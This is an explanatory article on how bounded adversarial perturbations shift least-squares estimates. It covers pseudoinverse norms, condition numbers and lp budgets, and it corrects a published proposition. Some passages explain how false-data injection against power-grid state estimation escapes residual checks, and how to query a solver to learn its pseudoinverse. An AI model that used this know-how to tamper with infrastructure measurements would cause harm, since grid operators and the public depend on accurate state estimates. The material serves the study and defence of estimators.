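# How far bounded adversarial perturbations can move a least-squares estimate

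## The least-squares estimate and the attacker's budget

Least squares estimates unknown quantities from measurements that do not quite agree with one another. It chooses the values that minimize the sum of the squared mismatches between model and measurements. Chemists use it to draw calibration curves, and engineers use it to recover transmitted signals. Most treatments assume that the measurement errors are accidental. An adversarial perturbation is an error that an attacker chooses in order to push the estimate as far off as possible, and the attacker's budget is the limit on the size of that error.

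Research on adversarial perturbations has mostly dealt with neural networks, where researchers do not fully agree on why small changes to an input can do so much damage. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (Sofer, Shaked and colleagues, 2025) showed that classical solvers, which learn nothing from data, can be sensitive in the same way. Least squares is the simplest case. For the most common kind of budget, the farthest an attacker can move the estimate is the budget divided by a number that depends only on how the experimenter set up the measurements.

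### Fitting by least squares

An experimenter takes n measurements and writes them as a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The m unknowns form a second list, s. The model is that each measurement is a weighted sum of the unknowns plus some error, with weights that the experimenter knows in advance. These weights fill a table with n rows and m columns, the design matrix A, and the whole model then fits on one line:

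x = As + noise

The product As is the list of n predictions. We get each one by multiplying the weights in a row of A by the matching unknowns and adding the results. In imaging, s is a picture and A describes the physics of the scanner. People in that field call A the forward operator or the measurement matrix.

When there are more measurements than unknowns, usually no s reproduces x exactly. The least-squares estimate s* is the s that minimises ‖x − As‖², where ‖·‖ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The residual, x − As*, is the part of x that the fit leaves unexplained.

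A little geometry gives s*. As s varies, the predictions As sweep out a flat surface inside the space of all possible measurement lists (a plane, if there are two unknowns). The actual measurements x generally lie off that surface, and the nearest point on it is the foot of the perpendicular. So the residual must be at right angles to every column of A. Two lists are at right angles when the products of their matching entries add up to zero, which means that Aᵀ(x − As*) = 0, where the transpose Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Rearranging gives the normal equations:

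AᵀA s* = Aᵀx

These are m equations in m unknowns. If the columns of A are independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, then AᵀA has an inverse and

s* = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀx = A⁺x

The matrix A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. When the columns of A are independent, A⁺ undoes A, meaning that A⁺As = s for every s. The pseudoinverse also exists when the columns are dependent, as they always are when there are more unknowns than measurements. Many s then fit the measurements x equally well, and A⁺x is the shortest of them.

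A⁺ does not depend on x, which is the property that matters most to an attacker. Adding a perturbation δ to the measurements changes the estimate by exactly A⁺δ, whatever the measurements were.

### A straight line through three nearby times

If a quantity changes at a constant rate, we can model its measurement at time t as s₁ + s₂t, where the unknowns are the intercept s₁ (the value at time zero) and the slope s₂. Measuring at times 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 gives A the rows (1, 0.9), (1, 1.0) and (1, 1.1). Then AᵀA = [3, 3; 3, 3.02], where the semicolon separates the rows.

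Suppose the three measurements come out as 1.91, 1.98 and 2.11. The normal equations are

3s₁ + 3s₂ = 6.00

3s₁ + 3.02s₂ = 6.02

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.02s₂ = 0.02, so the slope and intercept are both 1. The fitted values are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and the residual is (0.01, −0.02, 0.01).

The two equations are almost identical, and the slope is the small difference between their right-hand sides divided by 0.02. If the last measurement rises from 2.11 to 2.13, a change of less than one per cent, the right-hand sides become 6.02 and 6.042, the slope rises to 1.1, and the intercept drops to about 0.907.

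The pseudoinverse gives the effect of any change in the measurements. Its columns, one per measurement, are (5.33, −5), (0.33, 0) and (−4.67, 5). Each column lists how far the intercept and the slope move when that measurement rises by one unit. The second row shows that the slope is five times the difference between the last and first measurements, which is the rise between them divided by the 0.2 units of time separating them. The middle measurement has no effect on the slope.

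Three nearly equal times determine a slope poorly because any error in the rise is divided by a very short run. If the times were 0, 1 and 2, the run would be 2 and the same error would change the slope one tenth as much. The intercept is also poorly determined, because time zero is far from the data. When the line tilts around its middle point at t = 1, its value at t = 0 changes by as much as the slope does, in the opposite direction.

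### Singular values

For larger problems, reading the entries of A⁺ one at a time is impractical, so we use the singular value decomposition instead. Every matrix acts as a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then a second rotation (with a reflection sometimes in place of a rotation). Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, works through the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). It sends the arrow (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and the arrow (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which is the same length. Arrows in all other directions are stretched by factors between 1 and 3, so a circle of radius 1 becomes an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 1. These two stretch factors are the singular values of the matrix.

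In symbols, A = UΣVᵀ. Vᵀ first rotates the input so that the special directions line up with the axes, Σ then scales each axis by its singular value σ, and U rotates the result. Rotations preserve length, so only Σ stretches the input.

The singular values of A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, where an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it does not change. This follows from the identity ‖As‖² = sᵀ(AᵀA)s, so AᵀA determines how much A stretches any vector s. In the line-fit example, the eigenvalues solve λ² − 6.02λ + 0.06 = 0 and are about 6.0100 and 0.00998, so σ_max ≈ 2.4515 and σ_min ≈ 0.0999.

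The strongly stretched direction is close to raising the intercept and the slope together. If both go up by 1, all three predictions go up by about 2, which is easy to see in the data. The weakly stretched direction is close to raising the intercept and lowering the slope by the same amount. If the intercept goes up by 1 and the slope goes down by 1, the predictions change by only 0.1, 0 and −0.1, so two quite different lines are nearly identical at the measurement times.

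Fitting reverses this mapping by applying the pseudoinverse A⁺ = VΣ⁺Uᵀ, where Σ⁺ contains the reciprocals of the nonzero singular values of A. If A shrinks a singular vector to a tenth of its length, A⁺ stretches the result tenfold. For the line fit, the singular values of A⁺ are about 0.41 and 10.01.

The ratio σ_max/σ_min is the condition number κ, about 24.5 in the example, which relates relative changes in the data to relative changes in the solution. Graf stresses that forming AᵀA squares the condition number. For the line fit, this gives about 602, which is harmless. But a matrix with κ = 10⁸ gives one with κ = 10¹⁶, which leaves no accurate digits in ordinary double-precision arithmetic. The normal equations are fine for reasoning and for small examples by hand, but good software works on A directly.

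### Norms, balls and budgets

A budget limits the size of δ, which is usually measured by an lp norm, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Three of these norms cover most uses, and the table gives their values for the perturbation (0.03, 0, −0.04).

| Norm | How to compute it | Size of (0.03, 0, −0.04) | Shape of the ball in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | add up the absolute values | 0.07 | octahedron |
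| l2 (Euclidean) | square root of the sum of squares | 0.05 | ordinary round ball |
| l∞ | take the largest absolute value | 0.04 | cube |

The lp ball of radius ε is the set of all perturbations whose lp norm is at most ε. An l∞ budget suits an attacker who can change every sensor's reading by up to ε. An l1 budget caps the total change across all sensors, so the attacker can concentrate it on one sensor or spread it over many. An l2 budget limits the perturbation's energy, a natural measure for something like a jamming signal. For the same ε, the l1 ball lies inside the l2 ball, which lies inside the l∞ ball, so a budget of 0.05 means little unless the norm is also given.

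The norm of a matrix M induced by Euclidean length is the largest factor by which M can lengthen any vector, or the maximum of ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ over all nonzero v. It equals the largest singular value of M. So ‖A‖ = σ_max, and the pseudoinverse has norm ‖A⁺‖ = 1/σ_min, which is about 10.01 in the line-fit example.

The textbook chapter *Least-Squares and SVD* considers measurement errors that range over a round ball. The resulting errors in the estimate fill an ellipsoid centred on zero, whose axis lengths come from the singular values of A⁺. For the line fit, this is an ellipse about 25 times as long as it is wide. Its long axis lies almost exactly along the direction in which the intercept goes up and the slope goes down.

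### What defines an attack

Random noise spreads over all directions, including those that barely affect the estimate, whereas an adversarial perturbation of the same size is concentrated in the direction that moves the estimate most. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, measured the difference between their effects in image reconstruction and found it for a classical method as well as for neural networks.

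The estimate's sensitivity to an attack depends on several things besides the norm, including what the attacker can change. Sofer and colleagues let the attacker change the measurements x but keep A fixed. In *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (2020), the attacker sees the whole dataset and alters it, or adds points to it, to manipulate the regression coefficients. Changing the recorded times in the line fit would be an attack of this second kind, since the times are entries of A. According to *Solution of Least Squares Problems with Randomized Preconditioned Normal Equations* (2025), changes to the matrix tend to matter much more than changes to the measurements.

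The field's standard terms don't quite fit least squares. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data a model learns from, from evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a finished model. Its glossary defines an adversarial example as an altered input of the second kind that makes the model misbehave. A statistician who fits a line would call tampering with x poisoning, because the fit is the learning step. An engineer whose receiver solves a least-squares problem for each incoming signal would call the same tampering evasion, because x is the input, but the calculation is identical.

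A different problem with a similar name needs a different calculation. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) studies a regression already fitted to clean data. The attacker perturbs the features of a new case, which changes the prediction but not the coefficients β̂. Under a Euclidean budget ε, the absolute prediction error grows by ε‖β̂‖ in the worst case, so large coefficients make the model vulnerable. A model can do well against this attack but badly against one on the training data, or the reverse. In the line-fit example, where the coefficients are (1, 1), a budget of 0.01 on the features of a new case can shift a prediction by at most about 0.014, while the same budget applied to the three measurements before the fit can move the coefficients by about 0.1.

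NIST also classifies attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers know little or nothing about it and may at most submit queries and see the results, and gray-box attackers fall in between. White-box attacks assume a great deal, and researchers study them mainly to test a system against the worst case. Attacking least squares requires less knowledge. The shift is A⁺δ, so an attacker who wants to maximise it needs to know A but not the measurements. Keeping A secret offers little protection if the attacker can query the solver. Submitting a 1 for one measurement and 0 for the rest returns one column of A⁺, so three queries reveal all of A⁺ in the line-fit example.

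Finally, harm can be measured from the clean estimate or from the true signal. Sofer and colleagues measure it from the clean estimate, comparing what the solver returns with and without the perturbation. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel, 2023) measures it from the true signal, using measurements that already contain random noise z before the attacker adds anything. For each signal and noise draw, the paper takes the largest squared distance between the estimate and the true signal that a perturbation within the budget can cause. The average of these distances is its "robust risk". Genzel and colleagues also measure from the true signal, but start from noiseless measurements.

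If the columns of A are independent and there is no noise, the clean estimate equals the truth and the two definitions agree. With noise z, the estimate differs from the truth by A⁺z + A⁺δ, so the attacker's best choice of δ depends on noise that the attacker may not be able to see. The worst distance from the truth is at least the worst shift from the clean estimate, and exceeds it by at most ‖A⁺z‖, the error from noise alone.

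If we measure distance from the clean estimate, a solver that always returns zero looks perfect because its output never moves. Only a comparison with the truth reveals its error. Distance from the truth, however, includes ordinary noise as well as the attacker's effect, and the truth is usually unavailable outside simulations. The worst-case shift is the largest Euclidean distance between the clean and perturbed estimates over all perturbations within the budget. It measures only the attacker's effect, and we can compute it from A and the budget before taking any measurements.

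## The largest shift under a Euclidean budget on the measurements

A perturbation δ of the measurements moves the estimate by A⁺δ, so under a Euclidean budget ‖δ‖ ≤ ε the largest possible shift has length ε‖A⁺‖ = ε/σ_min.

### Deriving the maximum

The singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ pairs each nonzero singular value σᵢ with a unit vector vᵢ in the space of unknowns (a column of V) and a unit vector uᵢ in the space of measurements (a column of U). A maps vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, and the pseudoinverse A⁺ maps uᵢ back to vᵢ/σᵢ. The uᵢ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vᵢ. The uᵢ span the range of A, the set of all possible prediction lists As. A⁺ maps anything perpendicular to this range to zero.

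Any perturbation therefore splits into parts that we can follow separately:

δ = c₁u₁ + … + cᵣuᵣ + δ⊥

Here r is the number of nonzero singular values, cᵢ measures how much of δ points along uᵢ, and δ⊥ is the part perpendicular to the range. Applying A⁺ removes δ⊥ and divides each of the other parts by its singular value:

A⁺δ = (c₁/σ₁)v₁ + … + (cᵣ/σᵣ)vᵣ

Since the vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, Pythagoras gives the squared length of the shift:

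‖A⁺δ‖² = c₁²/σ₁² + … + cᵣ²/σᵣ²

Every denominator is at least σ_min², so the right-hand side is at most (c₁² + … + cᵣ²)/σ_min². The sum c₁² + … + cᵣ² equals ‖δ‖² − ‖δ⊥‖², which is at most ε². Hence ‖A⁺δ‖ ≤ ε/σ_min.

An attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget along u_min, the left singular vector for σ_min. The perturbation εu_min shifts the estimate by (ε/σ_min)v_min, and −εu_min shifts it equally far in the opposite direction. No other perturbation within the budget shifts it as far unless several singular values tie for smallest. Davenport (2021), in *Least squares in noise*, proves the same result by dropping the requirement that the coefficients cᵢ come from an actual perturbation, solving the easier problem, and then checking that u_min produces the optimal coefficients.

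In the line-fit example there are three perpendicular directions in which to perturb the measurements. With a budget of 0.1 they have very different effects:

| Perturbation of length 0.1 | Direction | Shift of the estimate | Change in the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.073, 0.002, −0.068) | u_min | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.055, 0.058, 0.061) | u_max | 0.04 | 0 |
| (0.041, −0.082, 0.041) | perpendicular to the range | 0 | 0.1 |

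The u_min perturbation raises the early measurement and lowers the late one. It changes the measurements from 1.91, 1.98 and 2.11 to about 1.983, 1.982 and 2.042. The fitted line's intercept rises from 1 to 1.709, and its slope falls from 1 to 0.293. Reversing all the signs of the perturbation would instead lower the intercept to 0.291 and raise the slope to 1.707.

An attacker can come close to the maximum shift without getting the direction exactly right. A perturbation at an angle θ to u_min still moves the estimate by at least cos θ times the maximum, so an error of 10 degrees reduces the shift by less than 2 per cent. In the line fit, adding 0.0707 to the first measurement and subtracting it from the last shifts the estimate by 1.0000, against a maximum of 1.0008.

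For a larger problem, all this can be computed from a singular value decomposition of A, using the smallest nonzero singular value and the matching column of U, which is u_min. Excluding zero singular values can make ‖A⁺‖ drop abruptly. If the three times in the line fit are 1 − h, 1 and 1 + h, then ‖A⁺‖ is close to 1/h for small h, so it is about 1,000 at h = 0.001 and keeps growing as the times move together. At h = 0 the two columns of A coincide, the small singular value becomes exactly zero, and ‖A⁺‖ drops to 0.41. The estimate is then very stable, but only because it no longer uses the data to tell slope from intercept. Rounding errors can turn a zero singular value into something like 10⁻¹⁷, so software has to treat singular values below some cutoff as zero, and ‖A⁺‖ can depend heavily on which side of the cutoff a value falls.

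### The ellipsoid of reachable estimates

By the same algebra, the perturbed estimates fill an ellipsoid centred on s*, with semi-axes of length ε/σᵢ along the vᵢ. For the line fit with ε = 0.1, the semi-axes are 1.00 and 0.04. *SVD Applications* (Boyd, 2012) uses the same ellipsoid to bound the true s. If all we know about the measurement error is that its length is at most ε, then the true s must lie in an ellipsoid of this shape around the estimate.

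When the columns of A are independent, a point s belongs to the ellipsoid exactly when ‖A(s − s*)‖ ≤ ε. An attacker who wants to move the estimate by a particular vector d can use the perturbation Ad, because A⁺Ad = d. Any other perturbation with the same effect is Ad plus a nonzero vector perpendicular to the range of A, so it is longer. The smallest perturbation that moves the estimate by d therefore has norm ‖Ad‖.

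The size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends heavily on the target. Raising the slope by 1 while leaving the intercept alone means adding 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to the three measurements, a perturbation with Euclidean norm 1.74. If the attacker lets the intercept fall by 1 at the same time, the perturbation shrinks to (−0.1, 0, 0.1), with norm 0.14. This is the smallest perturbation that raises the slope by 1, whatever happens to the intercept, and its norm is about a twelfth of that needed to change the slope alone.

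A perturbation of size ε can move a single unknown by at most ε times the length of the matching row of A⁺, which is 7.07ε for the slope and 7.09ε for the intercept. The same perturbation very nearly achieves both limits, so the two together can move by about 10.01ε.

It is natural to wonder whether least squares is a poor choice here, and whether some other way of combining the measurements would leave the attacker less room. Among linear estimators that return the true s when there is no error at all, none does better. Boyd proves this in a few lines. Write any such estimator as a matrix B with BA = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let Z = B − A⁺. Since A⁺A is also I, ZA = 0, and from this it follows that

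BBᵀ = A⁺(A⁺)ᵀ + ZZᵀ

The extra term ZZᵀ can only enlarge the ellipsoid, so ‖B‖ ≥ ‖A⁺‖. In Boyd's navigation example, which finds a position in the plane from four range measurements, using only two of the ranges gives a larger region of uncertainty than least squares on all four. In the line fit, drawing the line through the first two points and discarding the third would raise the worst-case shift from 10.01ε to 19.5ε. Estimators that accept some error even on clean data can have a smaller worst-case shift, a trade-off discussed with the other defences.

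### Why the residual does not reveal the attack

The worst perturbation leaves the residual unchanged, so it escapes the usual check on a least-squares fit, which takes a large residual as a sign that something has probably gone wrong with the measurements. The perturbation is a multiple of u_min, which lies in the range of A, and adding any vector in that range to the measurements shifts the fitted values by the same vector. In the line-fit example, the residual is (0.01, −0.02, 0.01) both before and after the attack.

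The attacker gives up nothing for this concealment. Any part of δ outside the range of A shows up in the residual and does not move the estimate, so an attacker who wants the largest shift has no reason to include it. Every cheapest targeted perturbation Ad is hidden in the same way. There is a simple reason why no cleverer test on the same measurements would help. If x = As + noise, then

x + Ad = A(s + d) + noise

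The altered measurements are exactly what the experiment would have produced without tampering, with the same noise, if the true unknowns had been s + d. To tell the two cases apart, the defender needs outside information, such as a reason to think s + d is implausible.

Electricity grids are the best-known practical case. A control centre estimates the state of the grid (mainly the voltage angles at its nodes) from meter readings, using weighted least squares in the simplified linear model. Dividing each reading, and its row of A, by that meter's standard deviation turns this into an ordinary least-squares problem. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the standard safeguard, in which the control centre compares the length of the residual with a threshold. It takes the threshold from the chi-squared distribution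 with n − m degrees of freedom to give a chosen false-alarm rate. They showed that an attacker who knows the grid's current configuration and can alter the meter readings can introduce errors that this safeguard misses. They also point out that both conditions are hard to meet, because the configuration changes often, normally only the control centre has it, and many of the meters are in protected places.

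The residual test misses the perturbation Ad for every d, however large, but a large change in the readings might attract attention for other reasons. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, study attacks that are both hidden and small. They restrict the attacker to directions with small singular values, which the grid's matrix shrinks strongly, so that ‖Ad‖ ≤ τ‖d‖ for some small τ. They then add a little random fluctuation so that the injected signal resembles sensor noise. Their proposed detector uses a history of earlier measurements, which a single fit lacks, to infer the directions in which the readings normally vary little. In simulations on standard test grids with 14 to 118 nodes, it detected attacks that several machine-learning detectors missed. Li and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of historical data, which they describe as a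 worst case, and expect the attack to weaken when the attacker's data are scarce or inaccurate.

The perturbation δ changes the fitted values As* by AA⁺δ, its orthogonal projection onto the range of A. This projection cannot be longer than δ, so the fitted values move by at most ε in Euclidean norm, however small σ_min is. The estimated unknowns can be off by a factor of a thousand and still predict the measurements almost as well as before.

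What matters, then, is how the experimenter uses the estimate. In the line fit, the height of the line at time t can move by at most

ε√(1/3 + 50(t − 1)²)

The largest shift in the fitted value is 0.58ε at t = 1 and 0.91ε at the two outer measurement times. It rises to 7.09ε at t = 0 or t = 2, and to about 71ε at t = 11. An attacker with a small budget can therefore move the smoothed values between 0.9 and 1.1 only slightly, but can move extrapolated values and the slope itself much further because the small singular value amplifies the perturbation.

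### Random noise of the same size

How much worse is an attacker than bad luck? Suppose the perturbation has length ε but points in a random direction, with all directions equally likely. On average each of the n perpendicular directions in measurement space receives 1/n of the squared length, so the average squared shift is

(ε²/n)(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σᵣ²)

The sum in brackets is ‖A⁺‖_F², where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Romberg and Davenport (2019), in *Stability Analysis of the Pseudo-Inverse*, derive the same average for independent Gaussian errors in the measurements, with the average squared length of the error in place of ε². The root-mean-square shift is therefore ε‖A⁺‖_F/√n, and the attacker's advantage over random noise is

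√n‖A⁺‖/‖A⁺‖_F

For the line fit, the random shift is 5.78ε and the attacker's is 10.01ε, a ratio of 1.73. The attacker's advantage is small because there are only three measurements, and a random direction in three dimensions is often fairly close to u_min. About one random perturbation in ten moves the line by at least nine tenths of the maximum.

In general, the ratio lies between √(n/r) and √n. It takes the lower value when all nonzero singular values are equal, and approaches the upper value when one is much smaller than the rest. The ratio can be large when there are many measurements, because a random perturbation then has only a tiny component along any one direction. With 100 measurements at each of the three times (n = 300), the ratio rises to 17.3.

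Taking more data, the usual remedy, may not help against an attacker whose budget grows with the number of measurements, n. Suppose each measurement carries independent noise with standard deviation ν. Going from 3 measurements to 300 cuts the root-mean-square shift from this noise from 10.0ν to 1.0ν. If an attacker has the same total energy as the noise, so that ε = ν√n, the worst-case shift is 17.3ν with either 3 or 300 measurements, because the larger budget exactly cancels the smaller ‖A⁺‖. If the attacker's total budget is instead fixed, the worst-case shift falls tenfold.

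Random noise is also easier to detect. On average, a fraction (n − m)/n of its energy ends up in the residual. This fraction is one third in the original line fit and over 99 per cent with 300 measurements. An experimenter can therefore estimate the level of random noise quite well from the residual, but cannot use that estimate to detect an attack along u_min.

The distinction also applies when the estimate is not a linear function of the data. In *Characterization of the Basin of Convexity for Multi-Snapshot Spike Deconvolution*, Kalra, Ferreira Da Costa and Lee (2026) study how to locate sharp pulses from blurred recordings, as in radar or seismic imaging. They use nonlinear least squares to fit the pulse positions to multiple recordings, or snapshots, in which the pulses keep their positions but vary in strength. No single matrix maps the data to the estimated positions, as A⁺ does in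 the linear case. For small noise, though, the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives at zero noise, approximates how noise shifts the estimated positions. Kalra and colleagues build their worst-case noise from the right singular vector for the Jacobian's largest singular value. For ordinary least squares, the Jacobian is A⁺ and this vector is u_min.

They prove separate error bounds for the two kinds of noise. With independent Gaussian noise, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√L because the noise averages out over the snapshots. This argument fails for deliberately designed noise, so they derive another bound that depends only on the noise's total size and on properties of the signal and the blur. They also find that, for signals whose pulse strengths are uncorrelated, the worst-case noise approaches a rank-one matrix as L grows. Every snapshot then contains the same disturbance at a different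 strength, so averaging does not remove it. For this worst-case noise, the covariance-based bound behind the Gaussian result is looser than the dedicated bound by a factor of √K. Both bounds contain unspecified constants, so they show how the errors scale but cannot predict the gap in a given case.

Kalra and colleagues ran simulations with three pulses, 20 snapshots and 51 frequency measurements per snapshot. In each trial they scaled the adversarial noise to the same total size as the Gaussian noise. Above a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5 decibels, the adversarial noise caused clearly larger errors than the Gaussian noise with both of the standard fitting algorithms they used. Below about 0 decibels, the adversarial noise made the estimator collapse, and the linear approximation behind the theory no longer applies.

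### When to use ‖A⁺‖ and when to use κ

Textbooks often summarise the sensitivity of a linear problem by its condition number κ, which answers a different question. eCampusOntario's *Sensitivity Analysis* derives both quantities side by side, ‖A⁺‖ for absolute errors and κ for relative ones. For a square, invertible A with x = As,

‖δs‖/‖s‖ ≤ κ‖δ‖/‖x‖

where δs is the change in the solution. It combines two facts, ‖δs‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖‖δ‖ and ‖x‖ ≤ ‖A‖‖s‖. Boyd notes that the same analysis holds for least squares. When the residual is not zero, the denominator on the right has to be the length of the fitted values As*, since the rest of x does not contribute to the estimate.

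In the line fit, the condition number κ is an upper bound on the growth in relative error, but the actual growth can be much smaller. With the estimate at (1, 1), the fitted values have length 3.47, so a budget of 0.1 is 2.9 per cent of that length. The worst-case shift of 1.00 is 71 per cent of the length of the estimate, so the relative error grows by a factor of 24.5, which equals κ to three figures. If the data had come from the line with intercept 1 and slope −1, the fitted values would be 0.1, 0 and −0.1, with length 0.14, and the same budget would be 71 per cent of that length. The worst-case shift would still be 1.00, as ε‖A⁺‖ predicts, which is again 71 per cent of the length of the estimate, so the relative error would not grow.

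So ‖A⁺‖ is the right measure when the budget and the harm are both absolute quantities, for example when an attacker can add up to a fixed number of volts to a signal and an error above a certain number of metres is dangerous. κ can then be badly misleading. If A is the identity matrix divided by 1,000, κ has its best possible value of 1, but ‖A⁺‖ is 1,000, so the estimate moves 1,000 times as far as the measurements do.

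κ is more useful when we know errors as percentages or as numbers of correct digits, which is the normal situation in numerical computing. Boyd gives the rule of thumb that a solution has about log₂ κ fewer accurate bits than the data, or 4.6 bits for the line fit. κ also suits an attacker whose budget is a percentage of the signal, if we want a guarantee before knowing what the signal will be. It is still only an upper bound in that case. Once x is known, the budget becomes an ordinary ε and ε‖A⁺‖ gives the exact shift.

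Both ‖A⁺‖ and κ depend on how we describe the unknowns as well as on the experiment. Suppose we describe the line by its height at time 1, the middle of the data, instead of its height at time 0. The rows of A become (1, −0.1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), its columns are now perpendicular, and its singular values are 1.73 and 0.141. ‖A⁺‖ falls from 10.01 to 7.07, and κ falls from 24.5 to 12.2. The measurements and the fitted line are unchanged, and an attacker can still push the line to exactly the same positions and shift its slope by up to 7.07ε. The only difference is that we no longer count the change in height at time 0, which is large when the line tilts, as part of the harm.

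Both ‖A⁺‖ and κ also depend on the choice of units. If we count time in tenths, so that the measurements fall at times 9, 10 and 11, a given change in the slope becomes a number one tenth as large. ‖A⁺‖ then falls from 10.01 to 7.13, but κ rises from 24.5 to 124.5, so the two measures rank the descriptions in opposite orders. The problem is that the length of s adds the square of an intercept to the square of a slope, and these are different kinds of quantity. It makes sense to scale the unknowns before computing ‖A⁺‖, so that a change of one unit in each matters equally. An experimenter who cares about one quantity, such as the slope or the height of the line at a given time, can avoid the problem by calculating the worst-case shift of that quantity directly.

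### Proposition 1 of Sofer and colleagues

The paper that extended adversarial examples to classical solvers contains a version of the ε‖A⁺‖ result with an error in it. In Proposition 1, Sofer and colleagues consider ordinary least squares with more measurements than unknowns. They state that, for any ε > 0 and any p ≥ 2, perturbations in the lp ball of radius ε can achieve

‖s*_adv − s*‖² ≥ ‖A⁺‖ε

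where s*_adv is the estimate from the perturbed measurements. The left-hand side is the square of the shift. The right-hand side is the largest shift under a Euclidean budget, without the square.

For p = 2, the largest possible value of the left-hand side is (‖A⁺‖ε)², so the printed inequality holds only if (‖A⁺‖ε)² ≥ ‖A⁺‖ε, which means ‖A⁺‖ε must be at least 1. In the line fit with ε = 0.01, the largest squared shift is 0.010, while the printed lower bound is 0.100. With ε = 0.1, the error is easy to miss because ‖A⁺‖ε is 1.0008 and squaring it barely changes it.

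For any p, the inequality fails once ε is small enough, because halving ε divides the left-hand side by four but the right-hand side only by two. The units also do not match. If the unknowns are in metres, the left-hand side is in square metres and the right-hand side is in metres, so switching to millimetres could make a true statement false.

The proof in their appendix points to the correct version. It starts from the identity ‖s*_adv − s*‖² = ‖A⁺δ‖² and chooses δ along the right singular vector of A⁺ with the largest singular value, which is u_min. It then asserts that the squared shift coincides with the right-hand side of the proposition. At that δ the squared shift is actually ‖A⁺‖²ε², so what the argument establishes is

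‖s*_adv − s*‖² ≥ ‖A⁺‖²ε²

The last step of the proof, which extends the result to p > 2, is sound. For those p, the lp ball contains the Euclidean ball, so the attacker can still choose any perturbation allowed in the Euclidean case. In the Euclidean case, the corrected inequality is an equality at the worst perturbation.

The slip probably comes from a missing square, but it matters most for small perturbations, which are the focus of research on adversarial examples. Under the printed bound, an attacker with a budget of one millionth could move the fitted line by at least 0.003, when the true maximum is 0.00001. The bound also implies that the shift per unit of budget grows without limit as the budget shrinks, which is impossible for a linear estimator.

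As of February 2026, the public record of the preprint by Sofer and colleagues listed one version and no correction. That version was submitted on 26 April 2025 and marked as under review for publication in the IEEE. Their broader claim, that a large ‖A⁺‖ makes the estimate easy to move, holds with the corrected inequality. The proofs of their bounds for solvers that stop after a fixed number of steps do not rely on Proposition 1.

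## Budgets measured in other norms

If the attacker's budget limits the lp norm of the perturbation, the worst-case shift is ε times the induced norm of A⁺ from lp to l2:

‖A⁺‖_(p→2) = the maximum of ‖A⁺δ‖₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ 1

The worst-case shift is proportional to the budget ε because A⁺ is linear. For p = 2, the factor multiplying ε is the ordinary pseudoinverse norm ‖A⁺‖. In the line-fit example, the worst-case shift is 7.31ε for p = 1, 10.01ε for p = 2 and 14.38ε for p = ∞. Only p = 1 and p = 2 have simple formulas that work for every matrix. For other p we usually have to use bounds, but these can be quite tight.

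### Exact values for p = 1 and p = ∞

An attacker with an l1 budget of ε does best by using all of it on one measurement. Any perturbation in the l1 ball is a weighted average of perturbations that change a single measurement by ±ε, so the shift in the estimate is the same weighted average of the columns of A⁺ times ±ε. An average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them, so ‖A⁺‖_(1→2) is the largest column norm. The columns in the line fit have lengths 7.31, 0.33 and 6.84, so the attacker should alter the first measurement.

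With an l∞ budget, the attacker can change every measurement by up to ε and should use the full ε on each. To see this, hold all the entries of δ fixed except one. The length of the shift is a convex function of the remaining entry, so it is largest at one end of the interval from −ε to ε. Repeating the argument for each entry leads to a corner of the cube. There are 2ⁿ corners, and opposite corners give shifts of equal length, so the line fit has four cases to check:

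| Signs of the perturbation | Change in intercept | Change in slope | Length of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, − | 10.33ε | −10ε | 14.38ε |
| +, −, − | 9.67ε | −10ε | 13.91ε |
| +, +, + | ε | 0 | 1.00ε |
| +, −, + | 0.33ε | 0 | 0.33ε |

With 300 measurements there would be about 10⁹⁰ pairs of corners, so this search is practical only for small n.

Unlike the worst perturbation for p = 2, these two change the residual. The perturbation (ε, ε, −ε) changes it by 0.82ε. Projecting this perturbation onto the range of A would leave the residual unchanged, but would raise the change in the first measurement to 1.33ε, which is over the limit. Among perturbations within the l∞ budget that leave the residual unchanged, (ε, 0, −ε) shifts the estimate most, by 14.14ε. For p = 1, the corresponding perturbation is (ε/2, 0, −ε/2), with a shift of 7.07ε. Leaving the residual unchanged therefore reduces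 the largest shift the attacker can cause under these budgets, though only by 2 or 3 per cent in this example.

### Bounds from the pseudoinverse norm

For p above 2, ‖A⁺‖ alone gives a lower and an upper bound:

‖A⁺‖ε ≤ worst-case shift ≤ n^(1/2−1/p)‖A⁺‖ε

The lower bound holds because the lp ball contains the l2 ball, as in Proposition 1. The upper bound comes from asking how long, in Euclidean terms, a perturbation in the lp ball can be. Hölder's inequality, applied to the squares δᵢ² and a list of n ones, gives

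Σδᵢ² ≤ (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(2/p) · n^(1−2/p)

Taking square roots gives ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n^(1/2−1/p)‖δ‖ₚ. The lp ball of radius ε therefore fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius n^(1/2−1/p)ε, and the Euclidean result applies to that larger ball. Sofer and colleagues use the same factor to extend their bounds for iteration-limited solvers to p > 2.

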